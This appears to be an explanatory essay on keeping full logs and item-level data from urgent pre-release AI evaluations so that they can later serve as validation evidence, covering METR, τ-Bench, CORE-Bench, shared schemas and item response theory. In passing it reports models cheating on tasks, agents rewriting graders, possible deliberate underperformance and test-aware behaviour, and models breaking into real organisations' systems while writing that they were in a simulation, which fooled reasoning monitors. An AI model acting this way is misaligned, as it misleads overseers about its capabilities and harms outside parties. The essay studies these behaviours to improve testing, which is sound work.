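# How AI evaluations made for urgent decisions can become validation evidence

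## What urgent evaluations leave behind and what validation requires

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. A decision-driven evaluation is one that people run to inform a particular decision by a particular date. Developers, government institutes and independent testing organisations run many of these in the weeks before a new model comes out, because someone has to decide by a fixed date whether to release it and with what safeguards. Evaluators routinely discard the individual responses once they have computed an overall score, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

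Several groups of researchers want to keep that material, and some want to compare it with how the models later behave in use. The aim is validation evidence, meaning data that bear on whether a test result supports the conclusion people draw from it. Such evidence is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and the real world, and says that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) do not by themselves reliably predict real-world behaviour.

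### A two-week test

In November 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models made by others, spent two weeks evaluating OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The testers received an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November they learned that the second checkpoint was final, and the next day that a bug might have affected it and they should ideally rerun everything. They sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

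Two weeks is not unusually short. For GPT-5, the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A list by miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, includes a window of three working days for the UK's AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.6. It also has Apollo Research, another testing organisation, declining to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments would have taken too long. (Claude did the research for the list and its author only spot-checked it, so the details need care.)

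In the November test, METR estimated the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software, each with an estimate of how long a person needs for it, and fitted a curve of success rate against task length. The estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Based on that estimate, samples of the model's written reasoning, and assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify, METR judged the model a low-risk step with respect to two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that acquires resources and evades shutdown on its own. It also extrapolated the trend in time horizons and put the worst case for April 2026 at 13 hours 25 minutes.

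That is useful to someone deciding about a release. METR published much more than the number and the judgement, and the extra detail shows how much the number alone would hide. Each task in the suite is an item, meaning a single question or task in an evaluation. Seven items looked broken, and excluding them raises the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. The model cheated in 14 of 385 runs, which the testers scored as failures. Scoring those runs as successes instead would have given a horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes. Making both changes gives about 5 hours 15 minutes.

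The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act, also affected the estimate. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, on a slightly different task set, the estimate fell below one hour. The testers also allowed 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, their largest budget up to then. Such choices are part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do in a test.

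None of this changed the conclusion. But METR could check only because it had the logs, which are full records of each run's inputs, outputs, tool calls, settings and grading. Someone who has only the result, "2 hours 42 minutes, low risk", cannot recalculate it under another rule, or even find out which rule was used.

METR (2026) had a worse problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if its cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The result therefore can't be used to check the November forecast either. The 11-hour estimate is below the forecast's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for April, but the 71-hour estimate is above it.

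Even a clean answer there would only compare one run of a test with a later run of the same test. The decision depended on a claim about the world, and METR used a separate argument to get from the score to that claim. It argued that AI agents generally do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, so the benchmark gives a rough upper bound. METR had some evidence for this: agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine, and its own study in early 2025 had found little or no productivity gain for experienced open-source developers. But these are only a few observations about earlier systems, and even a complete log of the November runs can't show whether the argument held for this model over the next six months.

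### Evidence from inside the test and from outside it

Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. That target, called the construct, is usually something nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists three questions to ask about a test: whether it covers the whole construct, whether its scores relate to other measures as they should, and whether its scores correlate with some external criterion, which is the only one of the three that requires evidence from outside testing.

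Much of the evidence for validation can come from item-level data, which record the response and score for every item instead of one overall score. Jiang and colleagues analyzed 567 questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and computed the correlation between models' scores on each question and their total on all the rest. On a sound question the correlation is clearly positive, because models that are strong elsewhere tend to get it right. One question had a correlation of 0.84. Others were near zero or negative, so some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on these.

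Their more striking result comes from 1,000 puzzles meant to test basic deduction. Each puzzle states which animals fear which, then asks what a named animal, such as a wolf, is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, puzzles with the same correct answer mostly ended up together. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore partly reflected which animal a model tended to name.

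Evidence of this kind can discredit a test, but it does much less to validate one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, because a benchmark can consistently reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its construct. Comparing a test with other tests helps somewhat, but the reasoning is circular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 56 benchmarks across 53 models, acknowledges that few if any benchmarks have passed such a check themselves, so a new one can only agree or disagree with old ones that may be invalid.

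The solution is to check the test against a criterion, an outcome measured later and independently. Predictive validity is how well test results forecast that criterion. For the November evaluation, the criterion might be the measured speed-up of research inside OpenAI over the following six months. Such checks are rarely published, but in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) committed in advance to forecasts of how often an OpenAI model would misbehave, then compared them with the rates in real traffic.

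Most archiving projects supply only evidence from within the tests themselves. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated their archive, OpenEval, by examining the quality of items, the internal structure of benchmarks and correlations with two other benchmarks. The data released with *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also consist of model outputs and scores. A researcher could use either dataset to find a bad test, but would also need data on how models were used, and a way to link the two, to learn whether a test that looked good had predicted anything.

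### From a run to a checked prediction

Turning an urgent evaluation into validation evidence takes six steps. Someone has to record the run in full, put the record into a shared format, state in advance what the result implies about later use, collect the outcomes, link them to the predictions and analyse them, and keep the whole collection usable by others. The works discussed here argue for different steps, and none covers all six.

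The call for fuller records is the oldest. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, asked researchers to publish the result for every test instance, and cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. In their example, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but its error rate was 34.5% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Readers could not have worked out this difference from the overall accuracy.

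For AI agents, which may take thousands of steps on one task, even a score for each item gives too little information. A coding agent gets the same passing score whether it understood the bug or copied the fix from the project's history. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that evaluators routinely examine the logs. When they examined logs from an airline customer service test, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered one measure of leading agents' performance by nearly 50%.

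Jiang and colleagues argue for the common format because a shared schema (a fixed list of named fields for storing every record) spares each research group from collecting and cleaning the same data itself. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers another such schema, with a community repository.

The US standards agency NIST held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), argues that findings from use should inform testing before release, but notes that reliable reference data and long-term tracking are hard to obtain. Outcome data also have to suit the comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving car companies, which file more crash reports when their cars drive more miles, even if the cars are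 no less safe. Comparing their safety therefore requires dividing crash counts by exposure, the amount of use in which a crash could have occurred. Linking evaluations to outcomes also depends on practical details such as whether the checkpoint tested was the one released, which was not true of the first checkpoint in the November case.

Evaluators need to archive many evaluations because checking a single one against its outcome gives almost no evidence of whether the test works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one release in twenty causes a certain harm. A worthless test rates every model "low risk", while a good test flags 80% of the harmful models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that a model is rated "low risk" and then causes no harm after release is 95% with the worthless test and about 86% with the good one, so that result is, if anything, slight evidence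 for the worthless test. Over a hundred such models, the difference becomes clear, since the worthless test misses all five harmful ones and the good test misses about one. No single evaluator sees a hundred comparable releases in a useful span of time, so evaluators must pool their records, pick outcomes common enough to count within one release, or both.

### Whether better tests should come first

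There is a serious case for spending the effort elsewhere, because poor tests yield poor data however well the data is stored. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* makes an early version of this argument, warning that results can swing with the wording of a prompt and shouldn't be trusted like results in a mature field.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% test only for risks the designers had already defined, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate that ignores how bad a failure would be. They also object to treating a proxy as the harm itself, since halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. If no item in a test covers a risk that later materialises, even a perfect archive of that test will contain no evidence about that risk.

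This argument seems right about coverage, and the 81% suggests that the problem is common, but it is less convincing about sequence. The flaw in the animal puzzles came to light because someone had kept the answers, and METR found its seven suspect tasks by reading failed runs. Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that designers cannot anticipate every exploit, that agents have already rewritten the code that grades them, and that more capable agents will probably find shortcuts that are harder to foresee. Burnell and colleagues wrote that changes in reporting must go hand in hand with changes in how people build benchmarks.

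Some defects can also be repaired later if the detailed results survive. Yu and colleagues propose estimating exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate or toxicity (95.1%), but requests involving hate or toxicity were nearly three times as common in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. A later analyst can make these estimates from refusal rates by category, but not from a single overall safety score.

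The urgent evaluations will happen anyway, but an outside tester's access to an unreleased model is temporary, so an unrecorded run may be lost for good. Jiang and colleagues point out that releasing responses requires no new runs, only conversion, checking and uploading. They concede that pooling data across many groups takes sustained work, and that work does compete with building better tests.

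Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, raise a harder problem that neither better storage nor more thorough testing would solve. A test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. In an older example they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. An archive of both runs would show later evaluators how much a first evaluation can underestimate a model, but they still couldn't tell how much the second had underestimated it. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model might underperform on purpose, and that such a model could begin causing harm during training or internal use, before there is a release to follow up. Evaluators can't wait for a catastrophe to validate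 their tests, so they have to check the tests against less severe outcomes and infer from those how well they would predict a catastrophe.

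## Recording a run so that others can reinterpret it

Evaluators have to choose what to keep from a run before anyone knows what later researchers will ask. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published official guidance on that choice in July 2026, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It wrote the guidance for outside organisations that test AI models, building on a draft from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces that draft and suggests that automated benchmarks may particularly suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources, as testing teams often are in the weeks before a release.

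The Network's guidance covers evaluations in which software, often another language model, grades the answers, and deals mostly with capability. It doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results, attempts to break safeguards, expert assessments, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether AI makes people better at a task. It also excludes tests of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. METR's November evaluation tested an agent, so for cases like that the guidance needs to be supplemented with research on agents' logs.

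### What to save, in the order a run produces it

The record starts with the purpose of the run. The Network asks evaluators to state in advance why they are testing and what exactly they mean to measure. If the evaluation is meant to inform a decision, it makes sense to record the decision and its date too. Otherwise, a reader two years later can't tell from the answers whether "low risk" meant low enough for a release with safeguards or without them.

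The record should also identify the exact checkpoint tested, because a product name can cover more than one. METR, for example, received two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within four days. The record should name the company serving the model, since providers may run the same model with different context lengths or in a compressed form, which can materially change its capabilities. It should also state whether safeguards were on and describe any attempts to get around them. Developers often switch safeguards off to measure what the underlying model can do, and the results then apply to a different system from the one the public will use.

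The setup includes the exact version of the test code, the prompts, and the inference settings, such as how much randomness the model uses and how long it reasons. The Network points out that outputs vary even with the randomness set to zero. Saving the settings therefore isn't enough to reproduce the answers, so evaluators have to save the answers too.

For an agent, the setup also includes the scaffold, tools, internet access and token budget. Kirgis and colleagues warn that an agent's instructions may come from a mix of the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, so it can be hard to work out afterwards which instructions the agent received.

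The Network wants teams to record every configuration they tried during elicitation, including which ones they dropped and why. A model that scores 40% with the first prompt anyone wrote probably has much more room for improvement than one that scores 40% after thirty rounds of tuning. Teams that tune prompts on the same items they report tend to overstate the result, so the Network recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for early exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It also suggests tagging each log as a debugging, development or final run so that later readers don't mistake one for another.

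A run produces inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results, and even error messages can matter. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages had included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

The last thing to record is the grading, for which Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping what the grader saw, the instructions it followed and the verdict it gave. Without these, a later analyst who disagrees with a score can't tell whether the grader misread the answer or applied a bad rule correctly.

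### Reading the logs of a disappointing test

The logs of a few hundred agent runs are too long to read through, so analysts need a method. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, drawing on practice at the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and elsewhere. Their worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They ran the set ten times (400 attempts), allowing up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the scores were unexpectedly low.

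They first settled the purpose of the analysis (step one), which was to find out whether anything had made the results invalid. They then put the logs into a searchable database and removed incomplete runs (step two). Next they read some of the logs (step three), which Dubois and colleagues say people are often tempted to rush or skip. In several low-scoring attempts, the agent had declined to take key actions, often calling them too dangerous, or had stopped partway through. The test had counted all of these attempts as failures to solve the challenge. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few more cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways.

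Step four narrowed the question to one that could be answered by counting: how often refusals occurred. Step five was to build a scanner, a language model instructed to read each transcript and put it in one of four classes: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. Early versions sometimes continued the hacking challenge in the transcript instead of classifying the transcript. Step six was to check the scanner against human labels. It chose the right class for 99% of 400 samples. Step seven is to use the results, for example by rerunning the model on the attempts it had refused.

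The 99% figure needs some caution because one researcher supplied the labels, and the team then changed the definition of avoidance after noticing that some models abandoned a challenge by declaring it unsolvable. The paper also identifies the scanner as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, a confusion that a good record would prevent. Refusals probably lowered the Cybench scores, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports the number of refusals the scanner found without giving a corrected score.

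Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the analyst wants to know. It should count if the question is what the released model will do for an ordinary user, because refusing is part of how the model behaves. But a refused attempt gives no information about the underlying skill, so it should not count if the worry is that an attacker will remove the refusals. With the logs, one test can inform both analyses, though the second will probably need new runs.

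### Scores that changed after a second look

Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which logs revealed scoring errors. They report that a scoring bug on HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They also report a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's performance on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can use a scientific paper's code and data to reproduce its results.

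The HCAST figure comes from a 2025 post by METR on X. Kirgis and colleagues don't specify whether it means 16 percentage points or 16% of the score, which anyone correcting an old result would need to know. The problem also went beyond one bug. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its suite of 170 and updated 53, generally because the task had a confusing description, was easy to game or had errors in its scoring function.

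The CORE-Bench figure is clearer. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard explains that regrading raised the score from 78% to 95%, so the 17 is in percentage points. The team had originally run each task three times by hand and accepted any number within an interval based on those runs. When the three runs gave identical results, the interval left no room for tiny rounding differences, so the grader marked correct answers wrong. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team checked the agent's answers on eight tasks by hand and accepted them all. It dropped a ninth task because its dataset had disappeared from the web.

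These errors had been much less apparent when the best agents scored around 20%. A flaw may appear only when a stronger model reaches it, which is a good reason to keep logs even from tests that seem sound. Evaluators can then apply the corrected rule to older models too. If they regrade only the newest model, part of its apparent progress will come from the change in grading. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has encrypted logs to download and instructions for decrypting them, so outsiders can do some of this checking.

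Kirgis and colleagues' study of the airline customer service test in the τ-Bench benchmark shows how much a reanalysis can change and how much judgement it involves. In the test, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up and change bookings while following a written policy. The test has 50 tasks, and the researchers had results for 13 models. They measured pass^5, the estimated probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five.

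They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed or on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks flawed. The expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in eight. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

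Those two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks. Removing that half of the test was therefore bound to nearly double the score, and the result depends entirely on whether the researchers picked the right half. A separate manual review at Amazon agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks. The language models were less reliable, and the researchers accepted about two thirds of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged. The models were also told to examine only failed runs, so they could help find scores that were too low but would have missed any that were too high. The benchmark clearly had serious problems, but the exact size of the correction is less certain.

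The same logs also made it possible to measure how often an agent gives in when a simulated customer presses it to break the airline's rules, which the benchmark's score doesn't show. In the 13 sound tasks with such a customer, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. An airline could count improper refunds after it starts using an agent. A researcher testing whether the benchmark predicted that count would do better to use the rate of giving in than the pass^5 score, and could calculate that rate only from the logs.

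### Searching old logs for something new

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used stored logs to find incidents that its tests were not designed to detect. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. In response, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 stored runs of its own cybersecurity tests two days later (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). By the day after that, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

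The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection. A summary record's entry for internet access would therefore have been wrong, and only the raw tool calls could have revealed the error. This is the best reason to keep full logs as well as a list of settings.

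Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the original three incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Part of the new evidence came from restarting the models at chosen points in the stored transcripts and changing what they saw next, which requires both a complete log and access to the model.

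These two reviews are clear cases of retrospective use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds less severe cases, including one in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anyone comparing Anthropic's scores from before and after October will need to know that the test conditions changed.

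### What an urgent test can afford to record

Keeping logs takes much less time and money than analyzing them. A team with only two weeks might reasonably object to all this, but the obstacles Kirgis and colleagues describe apply to log analysis, which they say is rare because it takes time and money and because no one is held accountable for skipping it.

Software can do most of the recording. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, stores structured logs as it runs. Text logs need little storage. If each of the 385 attempts in METR's November test had used the full budget of 32 million tokens, which is surely an overestimate, the text would take up about 50 gigabytes at four characters per token.

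Staff spend their time recording what the software can't log: which decision the test was for, what the developer disclosed about the checkpoint, whether safeguards were on, and why someone abandoned a prompt. At a guess, this takes a few hours over a two-week test if they do it as they go. Reconstructing the information a month later would take longer and produce a worse record.

The Network leaves open which practices a short-staffed evaluator should put first. A minimum record might look like this:

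| Stage | What to keep | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision, its date, and what the test should measure | Staff, in a short paragraph |
| Model | Exact version or checkpoint, provider, safeguards on or off | Staff, with help from the developer |
| Setup | Code version, prompts, inference settings, scaffold, internet access, token budget | Software, if the team keeps these in configuration files |
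| Elicitation | Every configuration tried, with a tag for debugging, tuning or final runs, and a line on why the team dropped it | Software for the runs, staff for the reasons |
| Run | Every input, output, tool call, tool response and error, including those of discarded runs | Software |
| Grading | The grader's instructions, what it saw, and its verdict on each item | Software |

A shared schema such as Every Eval Ever could hold part of this record. Who may see the logs is a separate question. Evaluators need to read some of the logs before the decision, because cheating or refusals may change the result it depends on, but building and validating scanners can mostly wait until afterwards. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking first at failures on tasks the model should have managed, successes after suspiciously few steps, and runs that ended close to a limit.

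A fixed budget might be better spent on more runs, though Kirgis and colleagues argue that close reading of a few logs yields more information. Which is better probably depends on whether anyone can still run the model. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the cost of one CORE-Bench run as $169, which may well be less than paying a researcher to read old transcripts for a day. But an outside tester who had an unreleased checkpoint for a week can't run it again after that.

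### What no log can repair

A log records only what the model did under the conditions of the test, so it can't make up for weak elicitation. In the CORE-Bench case, regrading added 17 points, but changing the scaffold had already added 36. The same model scored 42% with the leaderboard's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Nobody could have worked out the 78% score by analyzing the logs from the standard scaffold. A standard correction wouldn't have worked either, because the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold. The leaderboard's team was unsure why.

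Logs can contain hints of weak elicitation, such as a missing tool or repeated timeouts. They are less useful when a provider has served a degraded version of the model, which can be hard to detect from overall results. The Network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, but an unreleased model may not have any.

A model's reasoning is harder to record. Some logs include written reasoning, but models don't always write down everything that influences what they do. In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic later tested new monitors on the transcript, which check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

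The same difficulty affects tests in which the model behaves well. A model may act differently when it detects a test, and the Network warns that it may do so without writing anything about being tested. A model that behaves well only when observed could produce the same log as one that always behaves well, and telling them apart would require evidence from outside the test.

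## A common format and comparable scores across test versions

According to *Every Eval Ever*, the language model LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the MMLU exam, 63.7 from a harness called HELM and 48.8 from one called lm-eval-harness. A harness is the software that puts questions to a model and grades its answers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* recounts that researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, found the cause of the gap only after a lengthy investigation. Anyone who had pooled the two scores before then would have mistaken a difference in software for a difference in the model.

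### What goes into a record

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026 to put results like these into one format. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the schema, and about 110 commented less formally. Each record is a file with five blocks of information about one run on one model.

The source block records who produced the result, whether the contributor copied it from a paper or leaderboard or converted it from a run, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer or an independent party. Contributors must also name the harness, which would have explained the LLaMA gap. The schema has separate fields for when the test ran and when someone created the record, but only the record's creation time is required. That is a weakness for validation, because researchers need to know that a test came before the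 outcome it supposedly predicted.

The model block contains the developer, the model's name and whether the evaluator used it through a company's online service or ran it locally. The configuration block contains settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the record lists it as missing rather than giving an assumed default.

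The results block gives each score's metric, its possible range and whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxicity and poor if it measures the share of coding problems solved. Scores with the same metric name can also be calculated differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on one standard text if the calculation averages over tokens and 8.79 if it averages over words, although the model's predictions are identical.

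The last, optional block is a companion file of item-level data. Each line holds one item's input, reference answer, output and score or, for an agent, the full sequence of messages and tool calls. It can also hold a hash, a short code computed from the question and its reference answer, so that researchers can match identical items that are numbered differently.

### Converters and incomplete records

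Few evaluators would fill in all this by hand, so the project supplies converters for HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect. The Inspect converter copies the prompts, tools, limits and grader's instructions from the log, and replaces providers' different names for a model with one standard name. A validator then checks that the required fields are present and of the right type.

Converters can introduce errors. When lm-eval-harness has no numerical score for an item, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong. An analyst who didn't know this would count a missing score as a failure by the model.

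The schema accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 reporting formats. The model count is probably too high, since the project's list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

Many of the records are incomplete. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, an average of 23% of rows give the temperature, 27% name the company or service running the model, and 30% give the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate. These shares are lower if every row counts equally, because some large sources have sparse records. By that count, about 98% of rows don't name the company or service. Roughly 71% of the runs come from one source, alphaXiv, a website built around research papers.

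Item-level data are much scarcer than overall scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) counts 36 benchmarks and 165 models in the repository's item-level collection, with results for only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairings. Of all pairs of models, 59% have no benchmark in common.

Accepting partial records seems right for a survey of how the field reports its results. It suits validation less well, because an analyst who drops the incomplete records may be left with an unusual sample. But rerunning everything is expensive. The project estimates that reproducing its collection would cost roughly $220,000 to $370,000 at mid-range and high-end model prices, excluding the extra expense of testing agents.

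### Rerunning old tests in the new format

The project also tried to reproduce some published results. The team reran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks. It converted the official results and its own to the schema and compared the scores item by item. The items matched in 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs.

The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same product. The official and new runs each had 1,000 items with the same item numbers, but the hashes showed that the runs had no items in common. HELM had drawn the items from a table using a fixed random seed, and a newer version of a data-processing library had put the table's rows in a different order. Matching by item number would have compared answers to different questions.

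The largest disagreement among the comparisons that worked was for Pythia on a reasoning test. Its official answers were all empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. In the official run, each answer began with a line break, which was also the signal to stop, so HELM trimmed the answer to nothing. The converted records showed the empty answers, but the team needed HELM's own files to find out why.

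On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two runs agreed on about 92% of scores for each model. The test uses a high temperature, so some disagreement is normal and doesn't necessarily mean that either run has an error. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is less than 1 unless the model always succeeds or always fails.

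The study tested small models on single prompts, so it provides little evidence about how well the format would capture an agent that takes thousands of steps.

### A repository of items and a layer for readers

OpenEval, the archive described in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each item has about 67 responses on average, and each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models. OpenEval groups responses by item, whereas Every Eval Ever organizes its data by run. OpenEval also keeps the original question separate from the adapted version that the model received. It is better suited to comparing many models' responses to one question, while a record of runs is better for finding what conditions produced a score. The two projects are working together to add OpenEval's results to Every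 Eval Ever, the larger repository.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer on top of such records to help people interpret them. It takes runs from Every Eval Ever, adds descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and reconciles different names for the same thing. For each result, readers can see whether the settings needed for a rerun are recorded, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different reporters agree. They can view this information in technical detail or in plain language.

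The layer makes gaps in reporting easy to count. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Reuel and colleagues could compare several organisations' scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences may be noise. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, one source gave the model QwQ-32B a score of 76.4 and another gave it 12.0, a 64-point gap that is too large to be noise.

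### Why a common format isn't enough

Two complete records may still not be comparable, because tests change, as METR's task suite did in January. An archive covering years of releases will contain many such changes, since evaluators have to replace items that models have mastered, that have leaked, or that turn out to be broken.

Percentages can't show how much harder a new test is. Jiang and colleagues examined MMLU with 66 models from before November 2023 and MMLU-Pro with 72 models from after June 2024. They warn that the difficulties they found for the two sets of questions aren't comparable, because when most models answer a question correctly, the question may be easy or the models may be strong.

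Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, separates those two explanations. Its usual form for right-or-wrong items is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the probability that a particular model answers a particular item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2.

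The prediction depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and analysts often set it at the average ability of the models they tested. Separate analyses that test different models then have different zeros, so an ability of 1.0 in one doesn't mean the same as 1.0 in another.

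### Linking two tests through shared items

To make scores comparable across versions, evaluators can keep some of the old items in the new test. School testing also needs comparable scores, since pupils take different sets of items. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* says pupils of the same ability should get the same results whichever items they take.

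Suppose, with invented numbers and a equal to 1 throughout, that an evaluator replaces an old test with a harder one but keeps three items. An early group of models took the old test and a later group took the new one. Separate analyses give the shared items these difficulties:

| Shared item | Old analysis | New analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
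| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The items haven't changed, but they look easier in the new analysis because the later models are about 1.2 units stronger on average. Adding 1.2 to every ability and difficulty from the new analysis puts both tests on the old scale.

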